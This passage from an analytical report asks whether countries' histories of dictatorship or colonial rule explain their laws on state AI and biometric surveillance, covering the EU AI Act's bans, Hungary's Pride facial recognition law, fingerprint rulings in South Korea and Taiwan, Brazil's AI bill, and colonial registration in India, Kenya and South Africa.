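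### What Article 5 forbids

Most of the Act sets conditions for using AI. Article 5 lists the uses that the EU bans, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. Three of the bans are especially relevant to state abuse:

- **Social scoring.** Nobody may rate people by their behaviour or traits and then treat them worse for a low score, if the treatment is out of proportion or has nothing to do with the situation the data came from.
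- **Some predictive policing.** Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human judgment that rests on facts linked to a crime.
- **Live facial recognition by police in public places.** This ban has three exceptions.

Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains the other two exceptions. One covers a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack. The other lets police find someone suspected of a crime on the Act's list, if that crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

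Even then, police can use live facial recognition only if their country has passed a law permitting it, and that law may set stricter conditions than the Act does. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

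The ban has two large gaps. It doesn't cover police use of facial recognition to search recordings afterwards, which the Act treats as a "high-risk" use with its own conditions. The Act also doesn't apply to national security.

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the bans on police use rest on the EU's treaty power to protect personal data, while the other bans rest on its power over the single market.

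### From four bans to a compromise

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act contained four bans, summarised in a presentation in the Council of the EU's records. The ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities. The ban on live facial recognition was the only one with exceptions.

The Council, where national governments negotiate, then spent over a year loosening the rules for police. France chaired it in the first half of 2022 and circulated a text that would have made mass biometric surveillance easier, according to *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence* by the campaign group Statewatch. A later draft kept "sensitive operational data" from the authorities that enforce the Act, according to Statewatch's *Council presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology*. The governments agreed on a common position in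 December 2022.

The European Parliament, by contrast, voted in June 2023 by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a position that banned live facial recognition in public places without exception. The centre-right European People's Party had tried and failed to add exceptions. Parliament also wanted to stop police and border guards from using emotion recognition, software that guesses people's feelings from their faces or voices.

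Final talks began on 6 December 2023. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes an official who was in the room for a day and a half and said the negotiators reached the bans only at six in the morning, after a night on other subjects. Parliament gave up its full ban on live facial recognition in return for the approval procedure and the limited list of crimes. It also lost on national security, which a member of its negotiating team called one of the toughest battles.

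Parliament got some of what it wanted. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the final Act has more bans than the Commission proposed. The additions include a ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, but not on its use by the police.

The Act's preamble justifies limits on live facial recognition by the risk that people who feel watched will avoid demonstrations, which is much the same reasoning as in the German census judgment. It doesn't mention a dictatorship, or China, but preambles to EU laws rarely discuss history, so the omission is weak evidence of what members of Parliament had in mind. In one remark from the negotiations that does mention China, a lawyer for the European People's Party told Maggiore and colleagues that, under the national security exemption, France could ask the Chinese government for satellite pictures. Campaigners came closest to making a historical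 argument. Their open letter *Do not trade away our rights* (2023), published by the French human rights league LDH, traced emotion recognition to "eugenic, racist and ableist premises".

### Which governments wanted exceptions

Maggiore and colleagues obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of ambassadors from the 27 EU governments. The table lists the governments they name, grouped by each country's past.

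| Request | Post-authoritarian democracies | Other member states |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt national security | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania | Finland, France, Italy, Sweden |
| Allow live facial recognition for more crimes | Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia | Cyprus, France, Italy |
| Exclude prisons and border zones from the bans | Greece | None named |
| Keep the wider ban on emotion recognition from covering police | Portugal, Slovakia | Denmark, Netherlands |
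| Avoid a complete ban on predictive policing | Czech Republic, Spain | Finland, Ireland |

Eleven of the EU's 14 post-authoritarian democracies (79%) asked for at least one of these things, as did six of its eight long democracies (75%), so the past makes no visible difference. Germany, Italy, Austria, Cyprus and Malta don't fit neatly into either group. The documents don't record every government's view on every point, so a government missing from the table may still have wanted exceptions. But many requests would have to be missing, nearly all from long democracies, to produce the pattern that the wariness hypothesis predicts.

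Governments' requests often matched what their police were already doing. Spain and the Netherlands were the only members that admitted to using predictive policing. Greece, where many migrants enter the EU, wanted freedom to use AI at the border. France, which had already legalised AI video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics, also wanted police to be able to search for people involved in violent extremism by signs of their religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge. Portugal's constitution has kept this kind of information out of computer files since 1976, yet in 2023 Portugal too was arguing for fewer limits on police, at least on emotion recognition.

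Germany isn't in the table, but its position in 2021 is the best evidence for the wariness hypothesis. That year, the incoming government of the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP called in its coalition agreement for EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public places. In 2026, a government of the CDU/CSU and the SPD added live facial recognition to the federal police law. Germany's history of Nazi and Stasi rule was the same in both years, so it can't alone explain the change.

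### The Czech Republic

The Czech government supported the national security exemption and opposed a complete ban on predictive policing, even though the Czech Republic seemed likely to be a post-communist country that limits facial recognition, because public support for state surveillance there was below average in 2016. The government also chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, when the member states agreed on their common position.

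At home, the Czech interior ministry drew up a plan to legalise biometric surveillance at airports. Iuridicum Remedium, a Czech digital rights group, says in Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground* that the ministry was trying to get around the AI Act. If Czech voters are wary of surveillance, their government doesn't seem to have acted on that wariness. Slovakia shows a similar gap between public and government. Slovenia, Croatia and Poland are the three post-authoritarian democracies missing from the table, but their absence doesn't show that they wanted a ban.

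### Hungary's 2025 law

Hungary went further than asking for exceptions. In 2021 Viktor Orbán's government had restricted material for children that portrays homosexuality or a change of sex. On 18 March 2025 parliament passed a law, in a single day, that extended this restriction to public events. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the police now had to prohibit events that portray the same things, which in practice meant Pride marches. The law also changed the rules on facial images.

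Hungarian police could already use facial recognition for infractions (offences too minor to count as crimes), but only those punishable by custody. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* explains that the new law extended this to every infraction, including jaywalking. Attending a banned march also became an infraction, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police can send pictures from a march to a state forensic institute, which compares the faces with official records.

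The police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, then declared it a city event, arguing that the assembly law did not apply, but the police banned that too (Human Rights Watch, *World Report 2026*, 2026). Hundreds of thousands of people marched anyway. In *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre"*, Vatai (2026) gives an estimate of more than 300,000, compared with 35,000 the year before.

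The crowd came despite the threat of identification, though the threat may have kept some people at home. The turnout doesn't show that Hungarians care especially about facial recognition. Zita Hrubi, a spokeswoman for the march, told Vatai that many of the marchers had come more out of opposition to the government than support for LGBTQ people.

### Whether Hungary broke the AI Act

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told Euronews (2025) that Hungary's plan would violate it. The Hungarian minister János Bóka replied that there was no such thing as a Pride ban in Hungary. The European Commission took neither side. In Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*, a spokesperson says the plan's legality under the Act depends on whether the police identify people live or afterwards.

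If the police use facial recognition live at a banned march, the breach of Article 5 is hard to dispute. Joining the march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes and doesn't carry a four-year sentence, and none of the other exceptions fits. If the police collect footage and send it to the institute days later, Article 5 doesn't apply.

Campaigners argue that the Hungarian system counts as "real-time" under the Act. The Act's definition includes short delays, so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes. *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, an appeal from the digital rights network EDRi, calls the Hungarian technology "near real-time". That is plausible if the institute answers while the march is still going on. ECNL, a group that supports civil society organisations, reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that people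 saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs. The sightings don't show how quickly anyone compared the faces. ECNL adds that the use of facial recognition in Hungary was still unchallenged a year later.

So a government that wanted to identify peaceful demonstrators had a fair chance of doing so without breaching Article 5 if it delayed the identification. Data protection law and the right to protest might still have made this unlawful.

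### The digital omnibus

The rules for searching recordings are now likely to take effect later than planned. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that would simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The Council revised its negotiating position in April 2026, and Reuters (2026) reported that governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May that still needed formal approval from both.

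The Commission's proposal didn't change the existing bans, but the Council wanted to add one on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI* reports that France and Spain asked for it and that Germany and Slovakia supported them. Spain, Slovakia and the eastern part of Germany have a recent dictatorship in their past and France doesn't, but all four countries could agree on a ban that mainly restricts companies and their users.

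The delay matters more for Hungary because it postpones the rules for high-risk systems. One of these rules forbids police to search recordings for faces in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime. It might stop police from identifying everyone in a crowd to fine them, though Hungary could argue that an infraction is enough of a link.

### Hungary after the 2026 election

Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 years in power, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. On 21 April, between the election and the change of government, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the 2021 restrictions broke EU law. Prosecutors then dropped their charges against Karácsony and the organiser of the Pécs march.

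The police allowed Budapest Pride that June under the same law they had used to ban it. Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, interviewed Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union. Hegyi said the police could have relied on the EU ruling, because the ban on marches refers back to the restrictions the court had rejected. But they did not cite the ruling, which left the suspicion that they apply the law according to who is in government. He wanted parliament to repeal the ban before another government could use it.

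On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the restrictions on what children may see. Wells (2026) reports in *Hungary votes to scrap anti-LGBTQ+ restrictions introduced under Viktor Orbán* that the aim was to comply with the court's ruling, and that Magyar hadn't made LGBTQ rights a focus of his campaign. The vote may have removed most of what the ban on marches refers to. However, neither Wells nor Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026) mentions any change to the facial recognition rules. Meduza reports that human rights advocates called for a review of other discriminatory provisions.

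### The past, the party and the police

Hungarian police banned a march in 2025 and allowed it in 2026. The party in power explains this change much better than the country's communist past, which was the same in both years, and the EU court also played a part. Direct experience of the dictatorship didn't restrain Orbán's party, Fidesz, which began in 1988 as a youth movement against the communist regime. Orbán became famous the next year for demanding that Soviet troops leave.

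Magyar's supporters and opponents share the same history, but his majority has treated it differently. Németh (2026) reports in *A parlament megszavazta az ügynökakták nyilvánosságra hozását* that parliament voted in July 2026 to publish the files on informers. The organisers of that summer's Pride invited people to "finish the change of regime", using the Hungarian term for the end of communism, which in 2026 also suited the end of Orbán's rule. Both sides of Hungarian politics can claim to have broken with a dictatorship, but only Orbán's side passed the facial recognition law.

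Political party explains much less about the negotiations over the AI Act. In late 2023, Spain and Portugal had socialist governments and Italy and Hungary had right-wing ones, but all four asked for looser rules. All four also ran police forces. The members of the European Parliament, who had no police forces to run, came from the same 27 countries, with the same pasts, and most of them voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition. Magyar's government now runs Hungary's police, and it has the two-thirds majority needed to repeal Orbán's facial recognition rules.

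## Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan: AI laws after military and one-party rule

The EU AI Act holds countries with very different pasts to the same minimum rules. Governments elsewhere can write their own AI laws, so national history can influence those laws more. Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan are useful to compare because all three left authoritarian rule at about the same time. Brazil's generals handed over power in 1985. In 1987, mass protests forced South Korea's rulers to allow a free presidential election, and Taiwan's government lifted martial law that same year.

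All three states spied on their own people for decades, so the wariness hypothesis predicts that they would now tightly limit government use of AI. Brazil's Senate has voted for such limits, though with wide exceptions. South Korea and Taiwan have passed AI laws that mainly promote the industry and don't ban any police use of AI.

### Spying and registration

Brazil's armed forces overthrew an elected president in 1964 and created the National Information Service (SNI) within months. The SNI gathered information on politicians, students, trade unionists and priests, and had offices in ministries, state companies and universities. People could lose their jobs because of a bad report. Two of its chiefs, Emílio Médici and João Figueiredo, later became president. From 1968 the regime denied people accused of political crimes the right to have a judge review their detention. The dictatorship ended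 in 1985, but the SNI continued to operate until President Fernando Collor abolished it in 1990.

In South Korea, Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in May 1961 and set up the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) the next month. Its agents watched the opposition, newspapers and universities, and tortured suspects. In 1973 they kidnapped the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung, who later became president, from a Tokyo hotel.

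Park's government also registered the whole population. *주민등록번호 사용현황 실태조사 결과발표 및 토론회* (한, 이 and colleagues, 2006), a set of symposium papers on the use of registration numbers, traces the system to a law that the Japanese colonial government introduced in 1942, during the Pacific War. Park's junta revived it in 1962. In 1968, shortly before Park changed the constitution so that he could serve a third term, the government added people's military service and special skills to the register, and in 1970 it made identity cards compulsory.

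South Korea began fingerprinting in 1968, after North Korean commandos tried to attack the presidential palace. *Controversy over fingerprints*, a 2023 newspaper column by Yoon, says the government first took two thumbprints from each person and justified this as a way to catch spies. Since 1975 everyone aged 17 or over has had to give prints of all ten fingers.

Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987. The ruling Kuomintang (KMT), which had lost the Chinese civil war and retreated to the island, banned new parties and tried civilians in military courts. Its security agencies recruited informers on campuses, in workplaces and inside the opposition. For part of this period, the police also ran the household register. The informer files still affect politics. In 2021 Huang Kuo-shu, a member of parliament, admitted that he had informed for the security services as a young man. He left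 his party, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which had grown out of the opposition to martial law.

### South Korea keeps its fingerprints

In 2005 the constitutional courts of South Korea and Taiwan both ruled on whether the state could demand fingerprints from everyone who needed an identity card. The two places are unusually well matched for comparison because both were Japanese colonies until 1945, both then had anti-communist dictatorships, and both face a communist neighbour that claims their territory.

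On 26 May 2005, South Korea's Constitutional Court voted six to three to uphold the fingerprinting of all adults. It accepted that people have a right to informational self-determination, but ruled that the police could still store the prints on computer and use them in criminal investigations. *Case on Putting Ten Fingerprints on Application for Issuance of Resident Registration* (2015), the court's English summary of a later ruling, restates the reasons. The court held that two existing laws gave the police a legal basis, and it saw no alternative to collecting prints from the whole adult population, which it considered the most accurate and efficient means of identifying people.

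The 2015 case came from teenagers who had turned 17 and refused to apply for their cards. They lost, again by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that a fingerprint only identifies someone and reveals nothing about their body, finances or social life, so it is hardly sensitive, but advised parliament to state more clearly what the prints are for. The three dissenting judges objected that officials don't need all ten fingers, that no statute allowed the use of the prints in criminal investigations, and that the rule covered everyone without distinction.

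Neither Park's dictatorship nor the search for North Korean spies appears in the summary. A summary can leave things out, but these arguments about accuracy and efficiency would make as much sense in a country that never had a secret police. Critics of the system point out how unusual it is. According to *주민등록 지문날인제도의 위헌성*, a Korean legal article, almost no other state forces all its citizens to give ten fingerprints.

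### Taiwan strikes fingerprinting down

Taiwan's fingerprint rule dated from 1997, ten years after martial law ended. It required everyone aged 14 or over to give fingerprints to get an identity card. The interior ministry had drafted the idea, and 17 members of parliament also proposed it. The ministry's *全面換發國民身分證捺錄指紋說明* (2005) gives their reasons, which included identifying lost people and dead bodies, helping the police and preparing for electronic transactions. The members' leader, Ker Chien-ming, belonged to the DPP, a party with roots in the resistance to martial law, so the party did not obstruct the rule at first.

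The dispute over the rule became urgent in 2005, when the government planned to start replacing every identity card on 1 July. By then the DPP was in power. Its cabinet had asked parliament in 2002 and 2005 to delete the rule because it might violate basic rights, but the KMT opposed the change. Eighty-five members of parliament then challenged the rule in the Constitutional Court. Their lead petitioner was Lai Ching-te, who became Taiwan's president in 2024. The court suspended the rule on 10 June while it considered the case.

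In court, the cabinet defended the rule it had tried to repeal. It cited three polls from 2001 to 2003 in which about 80% of respondents approved of fingerprinting. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that the interior minister also pointed to Britain, where the House of Commons was considering a bill for identity cards with fingerprints, and to the United States, which had begun to fingerprint visitors.

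On 28 September 2005, Taiwan's Constitutional Court struck down the fingerprint rule with immediate effect. In *J.Y. Interpretation No. 603*, the judges treated fingerprints as far more sensitive than the Korean court had. They reasoned that because people leave prints on whatever they touch, a state that holds everyone's prints can link those traces to a person and could then compile a complete file on them.

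The law's failure to state why the government wanted the prints was enough to make it unconstitutional. The court nevertheless went through the purposes that the cabinet offered at the hearing:

- **Forged or stolen cards.** The new card had no space for a fingerprint, and the government had no plan to check prints in daily use. Photographs and other security features could do the job.
- **False applications.** The government had no figures on how often these happened. Officials would also have to rely on older records to confirm who someone was before taking their prints for the first time.
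- **Unidentified people.** The government counted 2,796 lost elderly people with dementia in welfare institutions and about 200 unidentified bodies a year. The court agreed that identifying them mattered, but didn't think it justified taking prints from everyone over 14.

The court also refused to rely on the polls because the cabinet had not handed over the survey materials. The judges added that public opinion alone cannot settle what a constitution means. If the reported 80% is roughly right, the court blocked a measure that most Taiwanese people wanted.

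According to the Taipei Times (2005), the court's representative explained that the government could still pass a new law after the ruling if it proved that a fingerprint database was necessary. The law would have to forbid any other use of the prints.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Taiwan's court referred to the authoritarian period only once, on a technical point. Some people had argued that the fingerprint rule was really meant to prevent crime. The court replied that crime prevention could no longer be a purpose of household registration, because Taiwan had ended its decades-long state of emergency and taken the register away from the police. The cabinet had also denied at the hearing that it wanted the prints to prevent crime.

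This mattered because criminal investigation was one of the main uses that South Korea's court had accepted. The end of authoritarian rule in Taiwan had separated the register from the police, while South Korea's police still held the prints they had begun to collect under Park. The past therefore probably influenced Taiwan's ruling, more through administrative reform than through memories of informers.

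But the judges could have read the same history differently. In *釋字第 603號解釋部分協同部分不同意見書*, one of them, 余, accused the majority of deliberately narrowing the law's purpose to leave out public order. The interior ministry's record supports him, because it shows that the members of parliament who proposed the rule in 1997 explicitly mentioned police work.

South Korea and Taiwan both lived under dictatorship, so that general experience cannot explain why their courts disagreed. If anything, we would expect the opposite result, because a dictator introduced South Korea's fingerprinting to control the population, while an elected parliament introduced Taiwan's. Judges who wanted to undo past abuse had more reason to strike down South Korea's.

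The difference in age between the two systems is a simpler explanation. South Korea had collected fingerprints for 37 years, and its police used them every day. Taiwan had not yet begun to collect prints under its rule, and the court noted that the government could issue the new cards without them. Striking down the Korean system would have been much more disruptive than striking down Taiwan's. This explanation resembles the habituation hypothesis, but it concerns institutions that had adapted to the system, whatever the public thought of it. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of a system's age from that of its legal purpose.

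German law also influenced both courts but did not determine the result. Both recognised a version of informational self-determination, and the Taiwanese ruling derives it from human dignity and the free development of personality, as the German census judgment did. The dissenting Taiwanese judge accepted the German precedent but argued that it did not extend to fingerprints.

### Identity cards and biometric data since 2005

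In January 2021, Taiwan's government suspended another identity project shortly before a trial was due to start. It had planned to replace paper identity cards with electronic ones containing a chip for signing in to online services. Human rights groups and legal scholars warned that officials could use the card to trace what people did across different services, and that no specific law limited this. Security experts feared that China could steal the data. The cabinet promised to pass a law before resuming the project.

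The critics could cite the 2005 ruling, which required a clear legal purpose for large collections of fingerprints. But Chinese hackers are a present threat from abroad, and fear of them would make sense even if the KMT had never kept files on anyone. In 2022 Taiwan's Constitutional Court also required clear legal rules for health insurance records, and gave the government three years to create a way for people to opt out of some research uses of their data.

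South Korea has had much less trouble with digital identity. Park's government built the resident registration system, and the system's card is now available as a phone app. According to Nationality for All's *South Korea*, the government began issuing the mobile version nationwide on 14 March 2025.

South Korea's court has nevertheless limited the state in other cases. In December 2015 it ruled that people must be able to change their registration numbers. Lee (2015), in *Resident registration number change should be allowed*, reports that the court left the existing law in force until the end of 2017 to avoid confusion. Large leaks of personal data had given people a reason to want new numbers, because a criminal could use a leaked number for life.

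The court's 2018 decision on DNA samples is more closely connected to repression. The court ruled, six to three, that the authorities could not take samples without giving people a chance to object. In *Court rules DNA collection procedure unconstitutional*, Lee (2018) reports civic groups' complaints that the police mostly took DNA from people in weak positions, such as union members and evicted residents. The dictatorship had also persecuted trade unionists, but these complaints were about police conduct under democratic governments.

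In January 2023 South Korea's human rights commission advised the government not to use remote facial recognition until parliament had passed a law on it. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint about the state supplying face images from airport immigration checks to train AI. It did not decide whether the practice was lawful. The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data to Private AI* explains that the project had ended in December 2021 and that the data no longer existed after March 2022.

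### Habeas data and phone records in Brazil

Brazil reacted to its secret files more directly than South Korea or Taiwan did. Article 5 of its 1988 constitution created habeas data, a legal action that anyone can bring, free of charge, to see and correct what a public database contains about them. The name copies habeas corpus, the action against unlawful detention. The drafters were writing three years after military rule ended, while the SNI, the regime's intelligence service, still existed, and its files were an obvious target.

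This is one of the clearest cases of past state abuse leading to a legal right, but the right is narrow. It lets people see and correct their files but does not stop the state from creating them. In 1990 the Superior Court of Justice decided that people could use it only after an authority had refused them the information. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the constitution protected the secrecy of data only in transit, not in storage. For three decades after the dictatorship, Brazil's constitution gave people fairly little protection against a state that wanted to build a large database.

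The Supreme Court changed its position during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 17 April 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro issued a decree that ordered telephone companies to give the national statistics agency, IBGE, the names, phone numbers and addresses of all their customers. IBGE wanted to interview people by phone because it could no longer send interviewers to their homes. The Brazilian bar association and four political parties challenged the decree. Justice Rosa Weber suspended it a week later, and the full court confirmed her decision in May by ten votes to one.

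The court accepted that official statistics were useful, but objected that the decree didn't define precisely how IBGE would use the data, demanded more than the agency seemed to need and contained too few safeguards against leaks or misuse. The decree required IBGE to publish a risk assessment only after it had used the data. Brazil's general data protection law, passed in 2018, was not yet in force.

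The reasoning drew heavily on German law. Justice Gilmar Mendes, who has a doctorate from the University of Münster, discussed the 1983 census judgment in his opinion. It was a close parallel because both cases concerned data for official statistics. The Brazilian court adopted the German argument about combining harmless details and recognised data protection as a separate right. Congress added this right to the constitution in 2022.

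In 2020 Brazilian judges protected people's data with an idea from West Germany, although their own constitution had a remedy that grew out of Brazil's dictatorship. This weakens the claim that a country's laws reflect its own history but doesn't refute it, because a country's past may affect which foreign ideas its judges choose to borrow. Justice Ricardo Lewandowski, for instance, warned that the greatest danger to democracy was no longer coups with rifles and tanks, which many Brazilians over 60 would have remembered, but growing control over private life through the mass collection of data.

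The new right to data protection has had less effect on the police. The 2018 data protection law does not cover public security or criminal investigations. Its drafters left these to a separate law, which Congress had not passed when the Senate voted on the AI bill in December 2024. Meanwhile, several states and cities adopted live facial recognition. São Paulo's Smart Sampa programme uses thousands of cameras to look for wanted people.

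### Three approaches to AI law

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Taiwan's parliament passed a law of the same name on 23 December 2025. Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber set up a special committee in 2025 but postponed its vote until 2026. If the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate. The table uses the Senate's version.

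| | South Korea | Taiwan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Protect rights and dignity, improve lives, strengthen competitiveness | Promote human-centred AI and industry, protect rights, strengthen competitiveness | Protect fundamental rights and democracy, support innovation |
| Main duties | Companies must label AI-made content and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI | Government must follow seven principles, classify risks and adapt existing laws | Companies and public bodies must assess high-risk AI; people can demand an explanation and human review |
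| Largest fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | 2% of Brazilian turnover, up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per breach |
| Police | Biometric analysis in criminal investigations is "high-impact" | No specific rules | Bans on live facial recognition, with exceptions, and on some crime prediction |
| Defence and security | Exempts AI used only for defence or national security | No specific rules | Exempts AI used only for defence |

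South Korea's AI law mostly regulates companies. Its duties fall on organisations that develop AI or offer AI products and services, so a police force that only buys a system may have few duties under it. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Taiwan's law is a set of instructions to the government. It puts the National Science and Technology Council in charge and directs the Ministry of Digital Affairs to develop a way of classifying risks. It creates no offences, and any strict limits will have to come from later laws or, as with fingerprints, from the Constitutional Court.

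Brazil's bill is the only one of the three that would forbid particular uses of AI by the state. It would ban social scoring by public authorities, and nobody could use AI to predict crime from someone's personality or past behaviour. It would also restrict live facial recognition, but with broad exceptions. Police could use it to find missing people and victims, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to find people with outstanding arrest warrants. The last exception would cover much of what Brazilian police already do with the technology.

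### Martial law in December 2024

South Korea's parliament was considering its AI law when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed fences to get in and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Many of the people who gathered outside recalled 1980, when soldiers killed protesters in the city of Gwangju under martial law. The national police chief later testified that a military intelligence commander had asked him to help trace the locations of leading politicians.

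South Korea's AI bill passed its main committee on 26 November, a week before martial law, and the full assembly approved it almost unanimously on 26 December, 12 days after impeaching the president. If the memory of dictatorship influences AI law, the effect should have been visible then, but the final law still exempted national defence and security and contained no ban on tracking political opponents.

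The timing is a partial excuse, because parties had negotiated the text for years and members had more urgent things to do that month than reopen it. Lee Jae-myung, an opposition leader whom the troops had been meant to arrest, won the presidential election in June 2025. He promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His government had more time to revisit the law, but it took effect with its security exemption in place. Memories of Gwangju helped bring people into the streets against soldiers but had no visible effect on the rules for AI.

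### Industry, foreign models and history

Industrial policy is the most convincing explanation for the South Korean and Taiwanese laws. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's memory for AI systems, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced AI processors. Both governments therefore have strong reasons to promote AI and avoid frightening investors, and their laws have long passages on research, data and support for companies. Brazil buys most of its AI from abroad, so strict rules would mostly affect foreign firms.

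South Korea and Taiwan reached opposite decisions on fingerprints, with Taiwan's judges taking the stricter position in 2005. Yet 20 years later, Taiwan's parliament passed an AI law about as permissive as South Korea's. The industrial explanation also accounts for this similarity, which history can't explain.

Foreign models explain more about Brazil. The Senate's bill follows the basic structure of the EU AI Act, banning the worst uses and imposing duties on high-risk ones, and has similar exceptions for facial recognition. A committee of legal experts wrote the first draft in 2022. The committee's rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, has a doctorate from the Humboldt University of Berlin and had written about the German right to informational self-determination. South Korea also borrowed the idea of stricter duties for riskier systems, but left out the bans. So the EU's model was available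 to all governments, and they took the parts that suited them.

Brazil's earlier AI bill is hard to explain by the country's history of military dictatorship. In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies voted overwhelmingly for a short text that consisted mainly of principles and created few enforceable duties, although the dictatorship was as much a part of Brazil's past then as in 2024. The stricter bill came after the Senate had asked legal experts for a new draft and the EU had provided a detailed example. Brazilian companies and politicians also weakened it, for instance by removing the algorithms that recommend social media posts from the list of high-risk systems.

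Brazilians are much more worried about AI than South Koreans, which is consistent with the difference between the two countries. But there is little sign that voters pushed either parliament towards its AI law.

History explains some older rules better than it explains the new AI laws. Brazil introduced habeas data in response to the military regime's secret service, and Taiwan's judges relied on a reform that had removed the household register from police control. In South Korea, by contrast, the police still hold the fingerprints of nearly every adult, because a military ruler began collecting them in 1968 and no democratic government has ended the practice.

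## India, Kenya and South Africa: colonial registration and digital identity

South Korea's population register goes back to a Japanese colonial law. Colonial and white-minority governments shaped registration even more in India, Kenya and South Africa, where officials used fingerprints and passes to control workers and suspects. If that experience made people wary of the state, we would expect these countries to limit what their own governments now do with fingerprints, face scans and AI. Their courts have set some limits, but judges rarely cite the colonial past as a reason. Politicians and business leaders mention it more often, sometimes as an argument against foreign companies.

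### Fingerprints, criminal tribes and passes

In 1858 William Herschel, a British official in Bengal, had a local contractor press his inked hand onto a contract so that he could not later deny having signed it. By 1877 Herschel was taking fingerprints from pensioners, prisoners and people who registered deeds. But officials still had no practical way to search thousands of cards for the one that matched a stranger's prints. The Bengal police solved this in the 1890s under Edward Henry, with a sorting system that owed much to two Indian officers, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose.

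The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 treated whole communities as criminals by birth. The colonial government could declare a "tribe, gang or class" to be habitual offenders, and no court could question the declaration. Members had to register, and officials could confine them to an area they needed a pass to leave. A revised act of 1911 also let officials take their fingerprints. By a common estimate, these rules applied to about 13 million people when India became independent in 1947.

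Fingerprinting soon reached southern Africa. Breckenridge, in *Biometric State*, attributes South Africa's unusual reliance on it to the links between India, Britain and the gold-mining region around Johannesburg. Henry went there in 1900 to organise the police. In 1906 the government of the Transvaal, then a British colony, moved to make Indian residents register and give fingerprints. Mohandas Gandhi, a lawyer working there, organised his first campaign of mass civil disobedience against this law.

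South Africa's pass laws controlled where black people could live and work. From 1952 a single "reference book" combined a man's identity papers with his employment and tax records, and the government later required women to carry one too. The police could arrest anyone who failed to produce it. The historian Michael Savage estimated that the authorities arrested or prosecuted more than 17 million people under the pass laws between 1916 and 1984. The Population Registration Act of 1950 classified every resident by race, and that classification determined where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools their children could attend.

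Kenya's pass, the kipande, was also a record of a man's work. The colonial government passed the law requiring it in 1915 and began to enforce it after the First World War. Kenya's Nation newspaper describes men wearing the papers in a copper container on a chain around their necks. Employers wrote in the papers, and according to Popula (2019), a worker whose sheet was full had to ask the District Commissioner for another. The system helped employers hold workers to their contracts and keep wages low.

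Weitzberg (2020), in *Biometrics, Race Making, and White Exceptionalism*, points out that the colonial state fingerprinted African men who left the reserves, the areas it had set aside for Africans, but never the whole population. African political groups protested from the early 1920s. In 1932 Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president, wrote that the rules made Africans "strangers in their own land".

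### What independent governments kept

In the late 1940s, the colonial government replaced the kipande pass with a register for people of all races, and white settlers protested. Fingerprinting continued, and Weitzberg argues that this attempt to remove race from the system made the practice more normal. Independent Kenya kept the register and made it compulsory for all men over 18, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Seeing the Unseen* (2020). Women joined only in 1978. Kenya's *Registration of Persons Act* is still the colonial law of 1947, with many amendments, including one from 2018 that created a national digital identity scheme.

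India repealed the Criminal Tribes Act in 1952, but several states then passed laws on "habitual offenders" that police often applied to the same communities. India also kept the Identification of Prisoners Act of 1920, which let police take fingerprints, footprints and photographs from certain convicts and people under arrest. In 2022 parliament replaced it with an act that covers almost anyone the police arrest and adds iris scans, biological samples and "behavioural attributes" such as handwriting. The national crime records bureau can keep this data for 75 years.

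The government presented the 2022 act as a modern replacement for an outdated colonial law. Mahua Moitra, an opposition member of parliament, replied that the colonial law had contained more safeguards. Both sides used the colonial past to make their case, the government for a wider police power and Moitra against it.

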